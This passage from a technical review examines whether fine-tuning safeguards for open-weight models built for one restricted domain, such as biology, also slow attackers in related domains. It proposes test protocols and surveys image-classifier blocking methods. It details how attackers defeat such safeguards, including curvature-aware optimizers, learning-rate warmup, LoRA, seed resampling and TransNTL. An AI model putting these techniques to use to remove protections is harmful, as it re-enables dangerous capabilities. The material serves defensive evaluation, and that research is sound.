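X contains all the attacker's inputs, one per row. K is the data covariance matrix, which records how much the inputs vary in each direction. The labels do not appear in H, so in this setting two tasks that use the same inputs have the same condition number, however different their labels are. This fits Deng and colleagues' argument that a loss without labels can suppress every task on the same images, although their method works differently and their attackers could change the whole network.

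By their definition, a model is immunized if its features make κ much larger for the harmful task than it would be on the raw inputs, without making it larger for the permitted task or harming performance there. Whether this is possible depends on how the feature extractor θ lines up with the data. Their Proposition 3.2 gives the singular values of the Hessian as

σ_i = Σ_j (σ_θ,i · (u_θ,i · q_j) · √γ_j)²

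The extractor stretches or shrinks the input along directions u_θ,i by factors σ_θ,i. The data vary along directions q_j by amounts γ_j. So the curvature is large where the extractor stretches a direction along which the data vary a lot. The formula gives the singular values only when the data do not mix the extractor's directions, meaning that u_θ,iᵀKu_θ,k is zero whenever i ≠ k. Otherwise it gives the curvature along each direction, and the ratio of the largest of these curvatures to the smallest can understate the condition number.

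Both tasks use the same extractor, so a developer is limited by the angles between the directions in which the two tasks' data vary (the singular vectors of their covariance matrices). Zheng and colleagues conclude that if these directions match perfectly, no extractor can maximize κ for the harmful task while minimizing it for the permitted one. This overlap is an obstacle to their goal, but it would help a developer who wants protection to extend to a second restricted domain.

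### A worked example

This example is invented and does not come from Zheng and colleagues' paper. A model has three independent features of the same size. The data in domain A vary along features 1 and 2, and the data in domain B vary along features 2 and 3. The domains are related because they share feature 2. At first, κ is 1 for both domains.

The developer protects A by shrinking feature 2 to a tenth of its size. Curvature scales with the square of the size, so the curvature along feature 2 falls from 1 to 0.01, and κ for A rises to 100. The same happens in B, although the developer used no data from B. According to the bound, an attacker in either domain now needs about 459 steps to cut the squared error to 1% of its starting value, since 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 0.01. The bound is a worst case, so training may go faster.

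The developer could just as well have shrunk feature 1. This protects A equally but does nothing for B.

| Feature shrunk to 0.1 | κ for A | κ for B | Steps for A | Steps for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | 100 | 100 | 459 | 459 |
| Feature 1 | 100 | 1 | 459 | 1 |

A and B are equally related in all three rows, so relatedness allows carry-over here but does not ensure it. The two safeguards would look the same if tested only in A.

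Scores at release might not show the difference either. If the model's original final layer multiplies the shrunken feature by ten, the model's outputs are unchanged. B then has carry-over without spillover, and the gradient rule would miss that carry-over.

Any harmless task that uses feature 2 together with a full-sized feature becomes just as slow to learn, so a developer can't use a shared feature to protect several domains without also slowing the permitted tasks that need it. Shrinking a feature also doesn't remove any information, so an attacker can undo the protection in both A and B by using an optimizer that rescales each feature to the same size, which returns κ to 1.

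In this linear setting, limits on how much B's data vary relative to A's can guarantee carry-over. If B's data vary at least a times and at most b times as much as A's in every direction, then κ for B is at least a/b times κ for A, whatever the extractor. For example, if a is 1/2 and b is 2, a condition number of 100 in A guarantees at least 25 in B. The three-feature example has no such guarantee because A's data do not vary along feature 3 and B's do not vary along feature 1.

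The amount of variation along each direction matters, as well as the directions themselves. Suppose that along the same two directions, A's data vary by 2 and 1, while B's vary by 1,000 and 1. An extractor that evens out B's variation gives B a condition number of 1 and A a condition number of 500. B gets no protection even though its directions match A's perfectly. This qualifies Zheng and colleagues' conclusion about matching directions, since different amounts of variation could also separate their harmful and permitted tasks.

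### How far the theory reaches

One experiment by Zheng and colleagues comes close to showing this kind of spread. They used a table of house sales, with predicting sale prices as the harmful task and predicting lot sizes as the permitted one. The two tasks used houses from different planning zones, described by the same 79 features. When they trained the extractor only to make the harmful task hard, that task's condition number rose 90-fold compared with the raw inputs, and the permitted task's rose 72-fold. When they also trained the extractor to keep the permitted task easy, the harmful task's condition number rose 19-fold and the permitted task's fell to about a twentieth of its original value.

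Protection spread almost completely to the second task when nothing opposed it, but not when the objective covered both tasks. This supports the idea that including B in the retain data limits carry-over. But the second task was permitted, and neither this experiment nor the paper's image experiments included a second restricted domain.

The equations also cover only linear features and an attacker who trains a new final layer. An attacker who fine-tunes the whole model changes θ too and can restore a shrunken feature directly. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis of curvature to whole networks. They point out that a developer could, in principle, also trap the attacker in a bad solution or start the model far from a good one. Curvature is the remaining option because bad solutions that training can't escape are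 rare in large networks, and pretrained weights are already close to good solutions for many tasks.

Their own method raises the curvature for every kind of data at once. It would slow fine-tuning in B whatever B is, but it would also slow fine-tuning for harmless projects. They also found that optimizers designed to account for curvature easily undid earlier safeguards. More generally, they proved that a sufficiently knowledgeable attacker can overcome a broad class of safeguards that work by slowing convergence. Carry-over that rests only on slower convergence would fail against the same attackers.

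### Whether training can reach a solution

The condition number describes a loss with a single valley, whereas a large network has many. Achille, Mbeng and Soatto (2018), in *Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks*, asked how likely fine-tuning is to get from the solution of one task to the solution of another. They treated the weights as a particle that rolls downhill while random jolts push it around. The jolts come from the random choice of examples at each step. The probability of getting from weights w₀ to weights w_f in a given time then has two parts:

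p = exp(−[U(w_f) − U(w₀)] / 2D) × ∫ exp(−(1/2D) ∫ [½ẇ² + V(w)] dt) dw

U is the loss, including a penalty on large weights, and D is the strength of the jolts, which grows with the learning rate and shrinks with the number of examples per step. The part before the integral, called the static potential, depends only on the difference in loss between the start and the end. The integral, called reachability, adds up all the paths between the two points. A path counts for less if the weights would have to move quickly along it (ẇ is their speed) or if V, which depends on the slope and curvature of U, is high along it.

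Two tasks can therefore be close without a likely path between them. *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance* (2019) makes the same point about its own distance measure, which gives only a lower bound on how feasible it is to move from one task to another.

Achille and colleagues found that their predictions broadly matched the time it took to fine-tune image classifiers from one dataset to another. Moving from a complex task to a simpler related one was usually easier than the reverse. For instance, a classifier trained on 100 kinds of object adapted readily to a related set of 10. If protection carries over with a similar asymmetry, protecting biology could help chemistry more than protecting chemistry helps biology, and a single number for the distance between them would not capture this. But none of these classifiers had been modified to resist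 fine-tuning.

Rosati and colleagues used this account to justify RepNoise, their method of turning the activations on harmful answers into noise. They simplified the probability to

p ≈ exp(−[L(θ*) − L(θ₀)]) × ∫ exp(−∫ ∇L(θ_t) dt) dθ

where θ₀ is the released weights and θ* is the weights the attacker wants to reach. They dropped the random jolts and set to zero another term, the divergence of the gradients, which they acknowledge might play a major role.

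They argue that raising the loss on harmful text before release makes this probability smaller. But in the formula, a higher starting loss makes the static potential larger. If fine-tuning ends at a loss of 1, raising the starting loss from 2 to 4 increases the first factor from e¹ to e³, about sevenfold, because the loss has further to fall. Any resistance would have to come from reachability. That is at least consistent with their experiments, in which raising the loss gave little protection against strong attacks until they added the noise term.

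In these terms, a safeguard built for A carries over to B if it makes the paths from the released weights to good solutions for B less likely. Checking this directly would require adding up paths through a space with billions of dimensions. The theory helps explain why closeness is not enough, but a developer can't use it to predict whether a safeguard will carry over between two particular domains.

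### Measures of relatedness

Other methods take less compute to estimate how related two tasks or bodies of text are. Researchers designed most of them to predict whether training on one task helps with another, and none appears to have been tested for predicting whether resistance to fine-tuning in one domain carries over to another.

The most direct approach is to train on one task, fine-tune on the other, and see whether the first task helped. Achille, Maji and colleagues (2019), in *Task2Vec*, define the transfer distance from task a to task b as

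D(a → b) = (E[ℓ_a→b] − E[ℓ_b]) / E[ℓ_b]

where E[ℓ_a→b] is the average error on b after starting from a solution to a, and E[ℓ_b] is the average error after starting from the usual initial weights. A negative value means that a helped. Taskonomy, a 2018 project by Zamir and colleagues, measured transfer between pairs of 26 visual tasks, from classifying images to reconstructing scenes in 3D, and arranged the tasks in a hierarchy. These distances record how well transfer worked after someone has done the training, so each new task needs new training runs.

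Learning A adds something to the model that B may be able to use, while a safeguard makes A harder to learn. In the worked example, an ordinary model that had learned to use feature 2 for A might well have a head start in B, but a safeguard that shrank feature 1 would not protect B.

Task2Vec estimates relatedness without these trial runs. For each task, it starts with the same pretrained image network and retrains only the last layer on the task's data. It then estimates how strongly the network's predictions depend on each filter, a small pattern detector within a layer. This sensitivity is called Fisher information. Two tasks are close if their predictions depend on the same filters in similar proportions.

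Achille and colleagues computed this for 1,460 classification tasks. The distances between species-identification tasks broadly matched the biological family tree. The researchers also used Task2Vec to choose among several specialized networks for a new task. On the species tasks, picking the network trained on the most similar task gave an average error 43% above that of the best possible choices. Always using the same general-purpose network reduced the excess to 30%. The excess fell to 10% only when they adjusted the distance to favour networks trained on more complex tasks. Similarity alone was therefore a poor guide even to which network would help, which is the kind of question Task2Vec was meant to answer.

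The method also has some support for language models. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) reports that the method can help choose a task to fine-tune a model on before the target task. In the paper's experiments with the language model BERT, it worked better than preferring larger datasets. These experiments again tested whether one task helps another.

Another option is to compare the activations that two datasets produce. Achille and colleagues found that average activations separated pictures of animals from pictures of clothes, but not different tasks on the same clothing pictures, such as recognizing denim and recognizing colours. Task2Vec could distinguish those tasks because it accounts for what the network has to predict.

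Under the condition-number theory, the labels do not affect the curvature for an attacker who trains a new final layer, which might help protection carry over between domains. When the features are not linear, the relevant matrix is the covariance of the activations themselves. The theory therefore suggests comparing the covariance of activations from domain A with that from domain B, at the layer where the attacker would attach a new output. Comparing average activations is not enough, since two datasets can have the same averages and vary in quite different directions. The covariance comparison would take little compute, but someone would still have to check it against actual fine-tuning.

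Text-embedding distance is easier still to measure. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists, and the distance between two subjects is the distance between their lists. RippleBench, for example, measures spillover by charting how much accuracy a model loses on topics at increasing semantic distance from the one it unlearned. This distance does not depend on the protected model, so it would be the same for every safeguard, and the same whether the model shares features between two subjects or keeps them separate.

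This last limitation could be serious, because the same relation can have opposite effects under different unlearning methods. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) studied entanglement, the degree to which two bodies of knowledge rely on the same internal features of a model. They estimated it from text, using one network of people, places and things that appear together in the Harry Potter books and another network, built from Wikipedia, for US senators. A question scored higher if it mentioned people, places or things close to the most prominent ones in the network. Before unlearning, the models answered high-scoring questions correctly more often, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51.

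One unlearning method trained the models to give generic answers in place of the real ones. The correlation weakened but stayed positive, between 0.16 and 0.33, so well-connected facts still tended to be easier to recall. The other method used gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs. The correlation became negative, between −0.14 and −0.25, so well-connected facts tended to be lost more often. Shah and colleagues suggest that such facts share weights with many others in the unlearned set, so gradient ascent damages those weights repeatedly.

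They also rewrote questions to mention more of the connected entities. Correct answers rose from 11% to 69% under the first method and fell from 13% to 4% under gradient ascent. The extra names may have given the models hints, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of entanglement. But hints alone would not explain the fall under gradient ascent.

Shah and colleagues measured recall and did not fine-tune the models after unlearning, so their results concern what a model still knows at release. In those results, how connected two facts were was not enough to predict the direction of the effect without also knowing the unlearning method. A measure of carry-over would probably also need to account for the method, but most of the measures above compare only the two domains.

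## How to test whether protection carries over

To find out whether a biology safeguard slows a model's learning of chemistry, a tester has to build the safeguard and then fine-tune the model on chemistry. The fine-tuning is routine. The harder parts are choosing what to compare the result with and making sure the attack was serious.

### The experiment and its comparisons

The tester builds the safeguard with biology text, attacks it with chemistry text, and measures the result with a separate set of chemistry questions. The retain data should contain no chemistry. The tester also has to choose the safeguard's settings without looking at chemistry results, because building ten versions and keeping the one that best resists the chemistry attack would in effect use chemistry to build the safeguard.

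Before the attack, the tester records the protected model's chemistry score, which shows any spillover. The tester then fine-tunes the model on the chemistry text and measures its score at regular intervals. Three other models go through the same training:

- An unprotected copy shows how quickly an attacker could ordinarily teach the model chemistry.
- A copy protected directly on chemistry, with the same method and a similar amount of data, shows how much resistance the method can provide there.
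- A model trained from scratch on chemistry shows when the released weights stop being useful to the attacker.

The last comparison works well for image classifiers. But a language model trained only on chemistry text might never learn to write properly, so a model pretrained on everything except chemistry is a better reference. O'Brien and colleagues, and Glarou and Jaggi, trained such filtered models for biology and medicine.

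The unprotected copy has to be fine-tuned on the same attack data as the protected one, because the protected model's scores alone don't show how much protection carried over. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* tested PATCHER on three attack datasets. On the dataset behind the result described earlier, PATCHER lowered compliance with harmful requests by about 38 points compared with ordinary safety training. On the second, models complied with 37% of requests with PATCHER and 70% with ordinary safety training, a difference of about 33 points. On the third, the rates were 71% and 76%, a difference of about 5 points. PATCHER therefore lost little of its protection on the second dataset and nearly all of it on the third.

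The tester also fine-tunes the protected and unprotected models on a harmless control task. If the protected model also learns this task more slowly, the safeguard may have made it harder to train in general, so its slow progress in chemistry is no evidence of carry-over. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends control tasks that models do badly without training, because a slowdown is hard to see on a task the model can already do. The control should also need about as much training as chemistry, because a model might learn a simple output format in 50 steps even if the safeguard makes any new body of facts much harder to learn.

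### How a weak attack can flatter a safeguard

A safeguard may only change which learning rate works best for an attack. If the tester attacks every model at the rate that suits the unprotected one, the protected model will seem resistant. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends trying rates from too low for any learning to high enough to ruin the model. Glarou and Jaggi compare models using the rate and schedule that break each one fastest. The tester also needs to limit how much general ability the model can lose during this search. When Hossain and colleagues removed this limit and looked only for the most harmful answers, one model's general-knowledge score fell from 59% to 18%.

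The optimizer and learning-rate schedule also matter. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that TAR, the method that trains against simulated attacks, produced enormous gradients in the first few steps of fine-tuning, which apparently damaged the model before it could learn anything. Raising the learning rate slowly over 100 steps and then lowering it avoided most of this damage, and the attack succeeded consistently. A biology safeguard that worked this way might also disrupt the first steps of chemistry training, but that protection would disappear if the attacker raised the learning rate gradually. Testers should also try both full fine-tuning and LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small set of added weights, because TAR resisted some full fine-tuning attacks but largely failed against LoRA.

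Changing the random seed can overturn a result. Qi and colleagues repeated three attacks from TAR's original evaluation five times each, changing only the seed. In the original evaluation, the model scored about 25% on dangerous biology questions after two of these attacks, no better than guessing. In the repeats, the best run of every attack exceeded 60%, close to the score of the unprotected model. An attacker can keep the best of several runs, so testers should report the best score along with the average, using the same number of runs for every model. They should also repeat the training that creates the safeguard. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned with three seeds in their main comparison but pretrained each model only once, so they can't show how much the safeguard varies between training runs.

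Overlap between the two datasets can make ordinary protection look like carry-over. Removing duplicates helps, but the classifier that sorts documents into domains makes mistakes. About 6% of the documents that met Glarou and Jaggi's threshold for medical suppression were not medical, although they set it high to avoid such errors. If the misfiled documents in a biology safeguard's training data are mostly about chemistry, the developer has protected chemistry directly. The datasets can also share a format. A safeguard trained on questions and answers may protect against attacks in that format more than attacks on that subject, so the tester should repeat the attack with articles.

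More training can also reveal that a safeguard covers only part of a related domain. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) separates whether a safeguard blocks unseen harmful examples from whether it lasts once some examples get past it. A biology safeguard might slow learning only from the chemistry documents that most resemble biology, and an attacker could then keep training on the rest. The tester should therefore vary both the number of distinct documents and the number of passes over them.

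If the model had chemistry knowledge to begin with, the experiment may only measure how long fine-tuning takes to restore it. A tester who wants to study how a model learns new technical material should start with a model that lacks that material.

### Measuring the result

The simplest measure is the score after a fixed budget, such as 1,000 steps. This makes models easy to compare, but the result can depend on when the tester stops. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six safeguards to four models and continued the same attack for 3,375 steps. All 72 runs made the model more harmful. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the protected models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, against 0.528 for the unprotected model. A test at that point would show almost no protection, even if the safeguards had slowed the attack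 earlier.

The other main measure is how much data or computation a model needs to reach a set level of performance. This better reflects the effort an attack requires, and it can reverse a ranking based on scores at release. In Glarou and Jaggi's models with 521 million weights, RMU initially lowered performance on medical questions slightly more than suppression during pretraining did. But the RMU model needed only 0.16 million tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model, while the model with suppression during pretraining needed 1.58 million.

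The threshold also has to measure an ability the attacker wants. Judged by how well the two largest models predicted medical text, suppression took about nine times as many tokens to undo as token filtering. But by the end of a longer attack, the two kinds of model answered medical questions about equally well. A model can also beat chance on a multiple-choice test without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing would score 25%. Fine-tuning could teach a model such patterns and make a safeguard look weaker than it is, so they also used questions that three other models couldn't answer from the choices alone.

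A tester shouldn't use a single long run to estimate how much fine-tuning a model needs to reach a threshold, because someone planning a shorter attack could raise the learning rate sooner. Zloczower and colleagues, for example, raised it from zero over the first 337 steps. If a model never reaches the threshold, the tester can report only that it needs more fine-tuning than the largest amount tried.

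Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, propose a measure that covers the whole attack. They multiply safety, the error rate on dangerous biology questions, by general capability at regular intervals, then take the area under the resulting curve. This distinguishes a model that fails at step 50 from one that fails at step 400, even if both end with the same score. It also penalizes a model that is safe because it no longer works. TAR scored 0.917 for safety over the attack but 0.144 for capability, and came last of eleven models. However, the area combines spillover and carry-over in one number, because a model that starts out worse at chemistry gets a better safety score even if it learns just as fast.

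### The carry-over share

The carry-over share is a summary measure proposed here, not an established one. It compares the protection that a safeguard built for A gives in B with the protection B would get from its own safeguard:

carry-over share = (H₀ − H_A) / (H₀ − H_B)

Each H is the harm score in B after the same amount of fine-tuning on B. H₀ is the score for the unprotected model, H_A for the model protected on A, and H_B for the model protected on B.

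Suppose the unprotected model reaches 80 and the model protected on B reaches 20, so direct protection lowers the score by 60 points. If the model protected on A reaches 65, the share is 15/60, or 0.25. If it reaches 86, the share is −0.1, and the safeguard has made B easier to learn. If it reaches 14, the share is 1.1, and protecting A worked better than protecting B. That last result could occur because the dataset for A was larger or cleaner, but it could also mean that the safeguard damaged the whole model.

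The ratio is unreliable when direct protection is weak. If the three scores are 80, 77 and 74, the ratio is 0.5, but an error of three points in the middle score would change it to 0 or 1. Even a high ratio is of little use to the developer if the safeguard is weak. The tester should therefore always publish the three scores, and include the ratio only when direct protection is clearly larger than the variation between seeds.

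The budget can change the answer completely, as these invented scores show:

| Steps of fine-tuning on B | No safeguard | Protected on A | Protected on B | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | undefined |
| 100 | 80 | 50 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 80 | 30 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 80 | 80 | 80 | undefined |

If the models first reach 80 at the steps shown, protecting A makes the attack take ten times as many steps, and protecting B makes it take a hundred times as many. A tester who measured only at 1,000 steps would conclude that no protection had carried over. The share also includes any spillover that fine-tuning has not yet erased, so the scores at release should be reported with it.

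### The full grid

Testing one pair of domains can't show whether carry-over depends on the domains being related. The tester needs a grid with a row for each protected domain and a column for each attack domain. The grid below uses invented scores, measured after a fixed amount of fine-tuning. A high score means the model learned the attack domain well, which is bad for the developer in the first three columns and good in the last.

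| Protected domain | Attack: biology | Attack: chemistry | Attack: cybersecurity | Harmless control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 70 | 60 | 90 |
| Biology | 20 | 50 | 60 | 89 |
| Chemistry | 74 | 30 | 64 | 90 |
| Cybersecurity | 55 | 48 | 20 | 62 |

The biology safeguard has a carry-over share of 0.5 in chemistry, because it prevents 20 of the 40 points that direct protection prevents. The chemistry safeguard has a share of only 0.1 in biology. Someone who ran only the first test might wrongly assume that a chemistry safeguard would protect biology as well as a biology safeguard protects chemistry. The two safeguards may change different features, as in the earlier worked example. One may also be stronger, so the tester should give both a similar amount of data and training.

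With the cybersecurity safeguard, the harmless score fell by 28 points, so the model has probably become harder to train in general. This could explain why the safeguard seems to protect biology and chemistry, with shares of about 0.42 and 0.55. Without the harmless score, cybersecurity would look more closely related to chemistry than biology does.

Rosati and colleagues filled in a small grid for RepNoise. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) has a similar grid showing whether training a model against one kind of bad behaviour also reduces others. Training only on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals, cut a measure of sycophancy from 1.00 to 0.42. But training against one problem could worsen another when the two called for opposite responses. These results don't concern resistance to fine-tuning, but they are a reason to expect some negative values in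 a grid that measures it.

Large grids take a lot of compute. O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. At that rate, testing the 16 cells above with three learning rates and five seeds would take 240 runs and about 8,160 processor-hours. A tester could use smaller models to find the promising cells, then repeat those at full size.

### Signs of a false positive

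Even when the harmless control looks normal, several other results should make a reader doubt a claim of carry-over:

- Fine-tuning on unrelated text restores the ability in B, so the safeguard was only hiding it. Qi and colleagues largely restored harmful answers in a RepNoise model with 100 harmless examples.
- Changing the prompt raises the score in B before any fine-tuning. An early TAR model scored about 25% on dangerous biology questions in the standard format, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues used the model's chat format and read its full answers.
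- The model refuses or fails ordinary questions in B. A later TAR model no longer had the prompt problem, but it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions.
- Harm stays low only in a model that has lost general ability. One of Zloczower and colleagues' protected models never exceeded 0.069 for harmfulness, but its capability score at release was 0.425, against 0.664 for the unprotected model.
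- Harm falls again late in the attack. In another of their runs it peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241, while capability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255. The model was probably breaking down.
- The claim rests on an average over many similar attacks. TAR's original evaluation averaged 28 attacks, 20 of which used the same biology dataset with different settings. An attacker needs only one that works.
- A safeguard built with the same method for an unrelated subject, such as cookery, protects B just as well. The protection then comes from the method, and the relation between A and B has little to do with it.

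## Evidence from image classifiers

Image classifiers are small, and many public datasets show the same objects or digits in different ways, so researchers could test with little effort whether protection carries over between image domains. Most experiments so far attack a classifier only in the domain whose data was used to build the safeguard. They still show how far the block extends to other domains at release, before any fine-tuning, and how easily fine-tuning removes it.

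### Blocking a domain at release

Work on blocking whole domains began as a way to protect companies' intellectual property. In *Non-Transferable Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) set out to train classifiers that work only on authorized kinds of data. One of their examples is a company that trains a recommendation system on adults' data and wants to prevent its use on teenagers.

Their method needs a source domain, where the classifier should work, and an auxiliary domain, where it should fail. If the developer has data from the domain to block, that domain is the auxiliary one. The loss is

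L = L_S − min(β, α · L_A · L_dis)

L_S and L_A are the classifier's errors in the source and auxiliary domains, L_dis measures how different the network's features are for the two domains, and α is a constant. Training lowers L_S and raises the product of L_A and L_dis, up to a cap β that keeps the blocking term from dominating. Wang and colleagues included L_dis because raising L_A alone might change only the final layer, which someone with a few labelled images could easily retrain.

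They expect the classifier to fail in domains that resemble the auxiliary one too. A second version, called source-only, uses no data from the domains it should block. It trains an image generator on the source data and uses the generated images, which differ from the real ones by varying amounts, as the auxiliary domain. Later source-only methods, which Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025) survey in *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, blur or sharpen the source images or give them random styles. All of these auxiliary images are variations on the source data, so they may be a poor guide to a domain that differs in some other way.

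Source-only training is meant to cover domains for which the developer has no data. Wang and colleagues report that it worked on several image datasets. But they measured accuracy without fine-tuning on the blocked data, so the results can show spillover but not carry-over. The method is also designed to make the classifier fail on everything except the source domain, which would defeat the purpose of releasing weights for others to adapt.

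### What fine-tuning does to the block

Hong and colleagues also built a benchmark, NTLBench, and used it to attack five methods. Each method used data from the domain it was supposed to block. The paper's main tables don't show whether a block extends to domains the method had no data from, though Hong and colleagues promise cross-domain results on a website.

The attacks used CIFAR-10 and STL-10, two sets of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. One served as the source domain and the other as the blocked domain. An ordinary classifier correctly classified 65.7% of the images in the blocked domain without fine-tuning. The attacker had a tenth as many images as the developer. The table gives accuracy in the blocked domain, where guessing would score about 10%.

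| Method | At release | After the best fine-tuning attack with labelled blocked-domain images | After an attack with source images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTL (Wang and colleagues) | 9.9 | 37.8 | 44.3 |
| CUTI-domain | 10.7 | 15.9 | 61.0 |
| H-NTL | 9.9 | 53.3 | 63.7 |
| SOPHON | 24.8 | 72.9 | 60.1 |
| CUPI-domain | 11.3 | 58.4 | 60.6 |

The attack in the last column, TransNTL, uses no images from the blocked domain. Hong and colleagues report that blocking one domain with NTL or CUTI-domain also makes the classifier worse on slightly altered images from the source domain, so the effect spills over into a domain that nobody targeted. TransNTL exploits this by training the classifier to treat the altered images like the originals, which also restores much of its accuracy in the blocked domain. A connection between two domains may therefore let an attacker unlock the protected one by training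 on the other.

After ordinary fine-tuning, CUTI-domain's accuracy in the blocked domain reached only 15.9%, but its accuracy in the source domain fell from 85.1% to 13.3%, so the attack probably broke the network before it could learn anything. An attack called PLUE, which uses unlabeled images from the blocked domain, raised accuracy there to 63.8% for CUTI-domain and 52.8% for NTL, and left both above 70% in the source domain. Ordinary fine-tuning might also have worked at a different learning rate. *Non-transferable Pruning* (Ding, Su and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned a CUTI-protected classifier of handwritten digits on a second set of handwritten digits. The classifier reached 56% accuracy at one learning rate and 96% at a rate a hundred times lower.

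Deng and colleagues also attacked NTL, as a comparison for their own method, SOPHON. They blocked CIFAR-10, and the NTL model scored 10.3% on it before fine-tuning. After one epoch of fine-tuning (one pass through the attack data), the NTL model scored 11.7% and an unprotected model scored 42.8%. The NTL model then reached 72.5% after five epochs and 84.4% after twenty, compared with 78.5% and 84.8% for the unprotected model. NTL had removed nearly all of the model's usable ability on CIFAR-10, but it delayed the attacker by a few epochs at most.

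Ding and colleagues explain why a high error at release gives so little protection. A classifier can fail because its features no longer distinguish the classes, or because it distinguishes them but assigns the wrong labels. In the second case, an attacker can reuse the features. Their method therefore makes the features of different classes more similar in the blocked domain, and also sets many of the network's weights to zero.

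The experiments measured resistance by fine-tuning each protected classifier on different amounts of data and comparing it with a network trained from scratch on the same amounts. The score is the area between the two accuracy curves, and it is negative when fine-tuning the protected classifier works worse than training from scratch. The experiments covered all 20 ordered pairs of five digit datasets, with one as the source and the other as the blocked domain. NTL and CUTI-domain had positive scores for every pair, so their weights still helped the attacker. The pruning method had negative scores for 16 of the 20 pairs.

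Its worst scores, 0.50 and 0.51, came from the two pairings of SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, with a set of synthetic colour digits. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the two datasets. The similarity was an obstacle because the developer was trying to keep one and block the other. It might help a developer who wanted to block both, but Ding and colleagues tested each classifier only on the dataset they had pruned it against.

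### SOPHON on five datasets

SOPHON, which simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the model's weights until that fine-tuning fails, gave much stronger results in its developers' own tests. Deng and colleagues trained a CAFormer network on ImageNette, which contains ten easily distinguished kinds of object, and made a protected version for each of five restricted datasets. CIFAR-10, CINIC and STL-10 (STL) show animals and vehicles, while MNIST (handwritten) and SVHN show digits. They used half of each restricted dataset's training images to build the protection and the other half for the attack. The table gives percentage accuracy after 20 epochs.

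| Restricted dataset | Training from scratch | Fine-tuning the unprotected model | Fine-tuning the protected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62.7 | 84.9 | 14.3 |
| CINIC | 51.3 | 74.4 | 8.8 |
| STL | 46.3 | 71.7 | 11.0 |
| MNIST | 98.4 | 99.0 | 11.8 |
| SVHN | 84.8 | 93.2 | 19.6 |

The protected versions still classified between 96.2% and 97.8% of ImageNette images correctly, compared with 99.6% for the original. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, with three fine-tuning methods, the protected model's final accuracy was between 10.4% and 15.2%.

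In the digit experiments, the attacker's fine-tuning probably left the protected network giving the same answer for every image. On SVHN, its accuracy was 19.6% after both one and twenty epochs, with no variation between seeds, which matches the share of test images that show the digit 1. On MNIST, accuracy stayed at 11.3% for 15 epochs, again the share of 1s. A network stuck in this way might be unable to learn any new task, but Deng and colleagues did not test this by fine-tuning the protected models on a harmless control task.

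Other runs show a different kind of failure. When Deng and colleagues fine-tuned the CIFAR-10 model at their lowest learning rate, its final accuracy was 1.0%. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so random guessing would score about 10%. To score so far below that, the model must still have been telling the classes apart but giving them the wrong labels. In Ding and colleagues' terms, it had the labels wrong but still had useful features.

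These features may be why more persistent attacks succeeded. The default attack used momentum, a simple method of updating weights, while Adam and Adadelta adjust the step size for each weight. With Adam, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 10.0% after ten epochs but had reached 50.2% after twenty. Another 30 epochs brought it to 75.6%, and Adadelta reached 78.8%. Both beat training from scratch, which levelled off much sooner, at about 64%.

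A high learning rate could also break the protection. At the highest rate Deng and colleagues tried, the protected model averaged 39.2% after 20 epochs, and the unprotected model 41.9%. The standard deviations were above 30 points, so some runs must have done far better than the average. Deng and colleagues consider this rate too high for fine-tuning, but an attacker could repeat the run and keep the best result.

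SOPHON did worse in NTLBench, where accuracy in the blocked domain was 24.8% at release and rose to 72.9% after fine-tuning. It also lowered accuracy in the source domain to 69.5%, from 88.2% for an ordinary classifier. Hong and colleagues used a different network and different datasets, so it isn't clear which change was responsible. Either way, the results on CAFormer don't establish how well SOPHON works in general.

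### What a grid of these datasets would show

Deng and colleagues attacked each protected model only with the dataset it was meant to resist, in both the main experiments and the appendix. The paper's reviewers noted that it is unclear how the results would generalize to untested domains. Five protected models and five datasets leave 20 untested combinations, which could be tested without new safeguards.

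The datasets are well suited to this. CIFAR-10 and CINIC have the same ten classes, and STL shares nine of them, with monkeys in place of frogs. MNIST and SVHN share all ten digits but look very different. The model protected on CIFAR-10 could show several patterns, each with a different likely cause:

| Attack dataset | Protection is specific to CIFAR-10 | Protection follows the shared classes | The model is hard to train on anything |
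|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | resists | resists | resists |
| CINIC | learns | resists | resists |
| STL | learns | resists | resists |
| MNIST | learns | learns | resists |
| SVHN | learns | learns | resists |
| Harmless control | learns | learns | resists |

Only the middle pattern would be evidence that protection carries over because the domains are related. The MNIST model would provide a harder test, because SVHN also contains digits but shows them in colour photographs instead of grey handwriting. If the model were also hard to fine-tune on SVHN, the protection would extend to digits that look different. If it were hard to fine-tune on neither SVHN nor the object datasets, the protection would depend on what MNIST images look like.

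Three of the datasets would complicate a test. CINIC extends CIFAR-10 and includes its images, so an attack on the CIFAR-10 model should use only the images that CINIC adds. STL has a tenth as many training images as CIFAR-10, so each epoch has far fewer training steps. After five epochs, even the unprotected model had reached only 19.9% on STL, which is too low for a tester to see much protection. MNIST is so easy that training from scratch reaches 98.4%, so an attacker has little need for the released weights.

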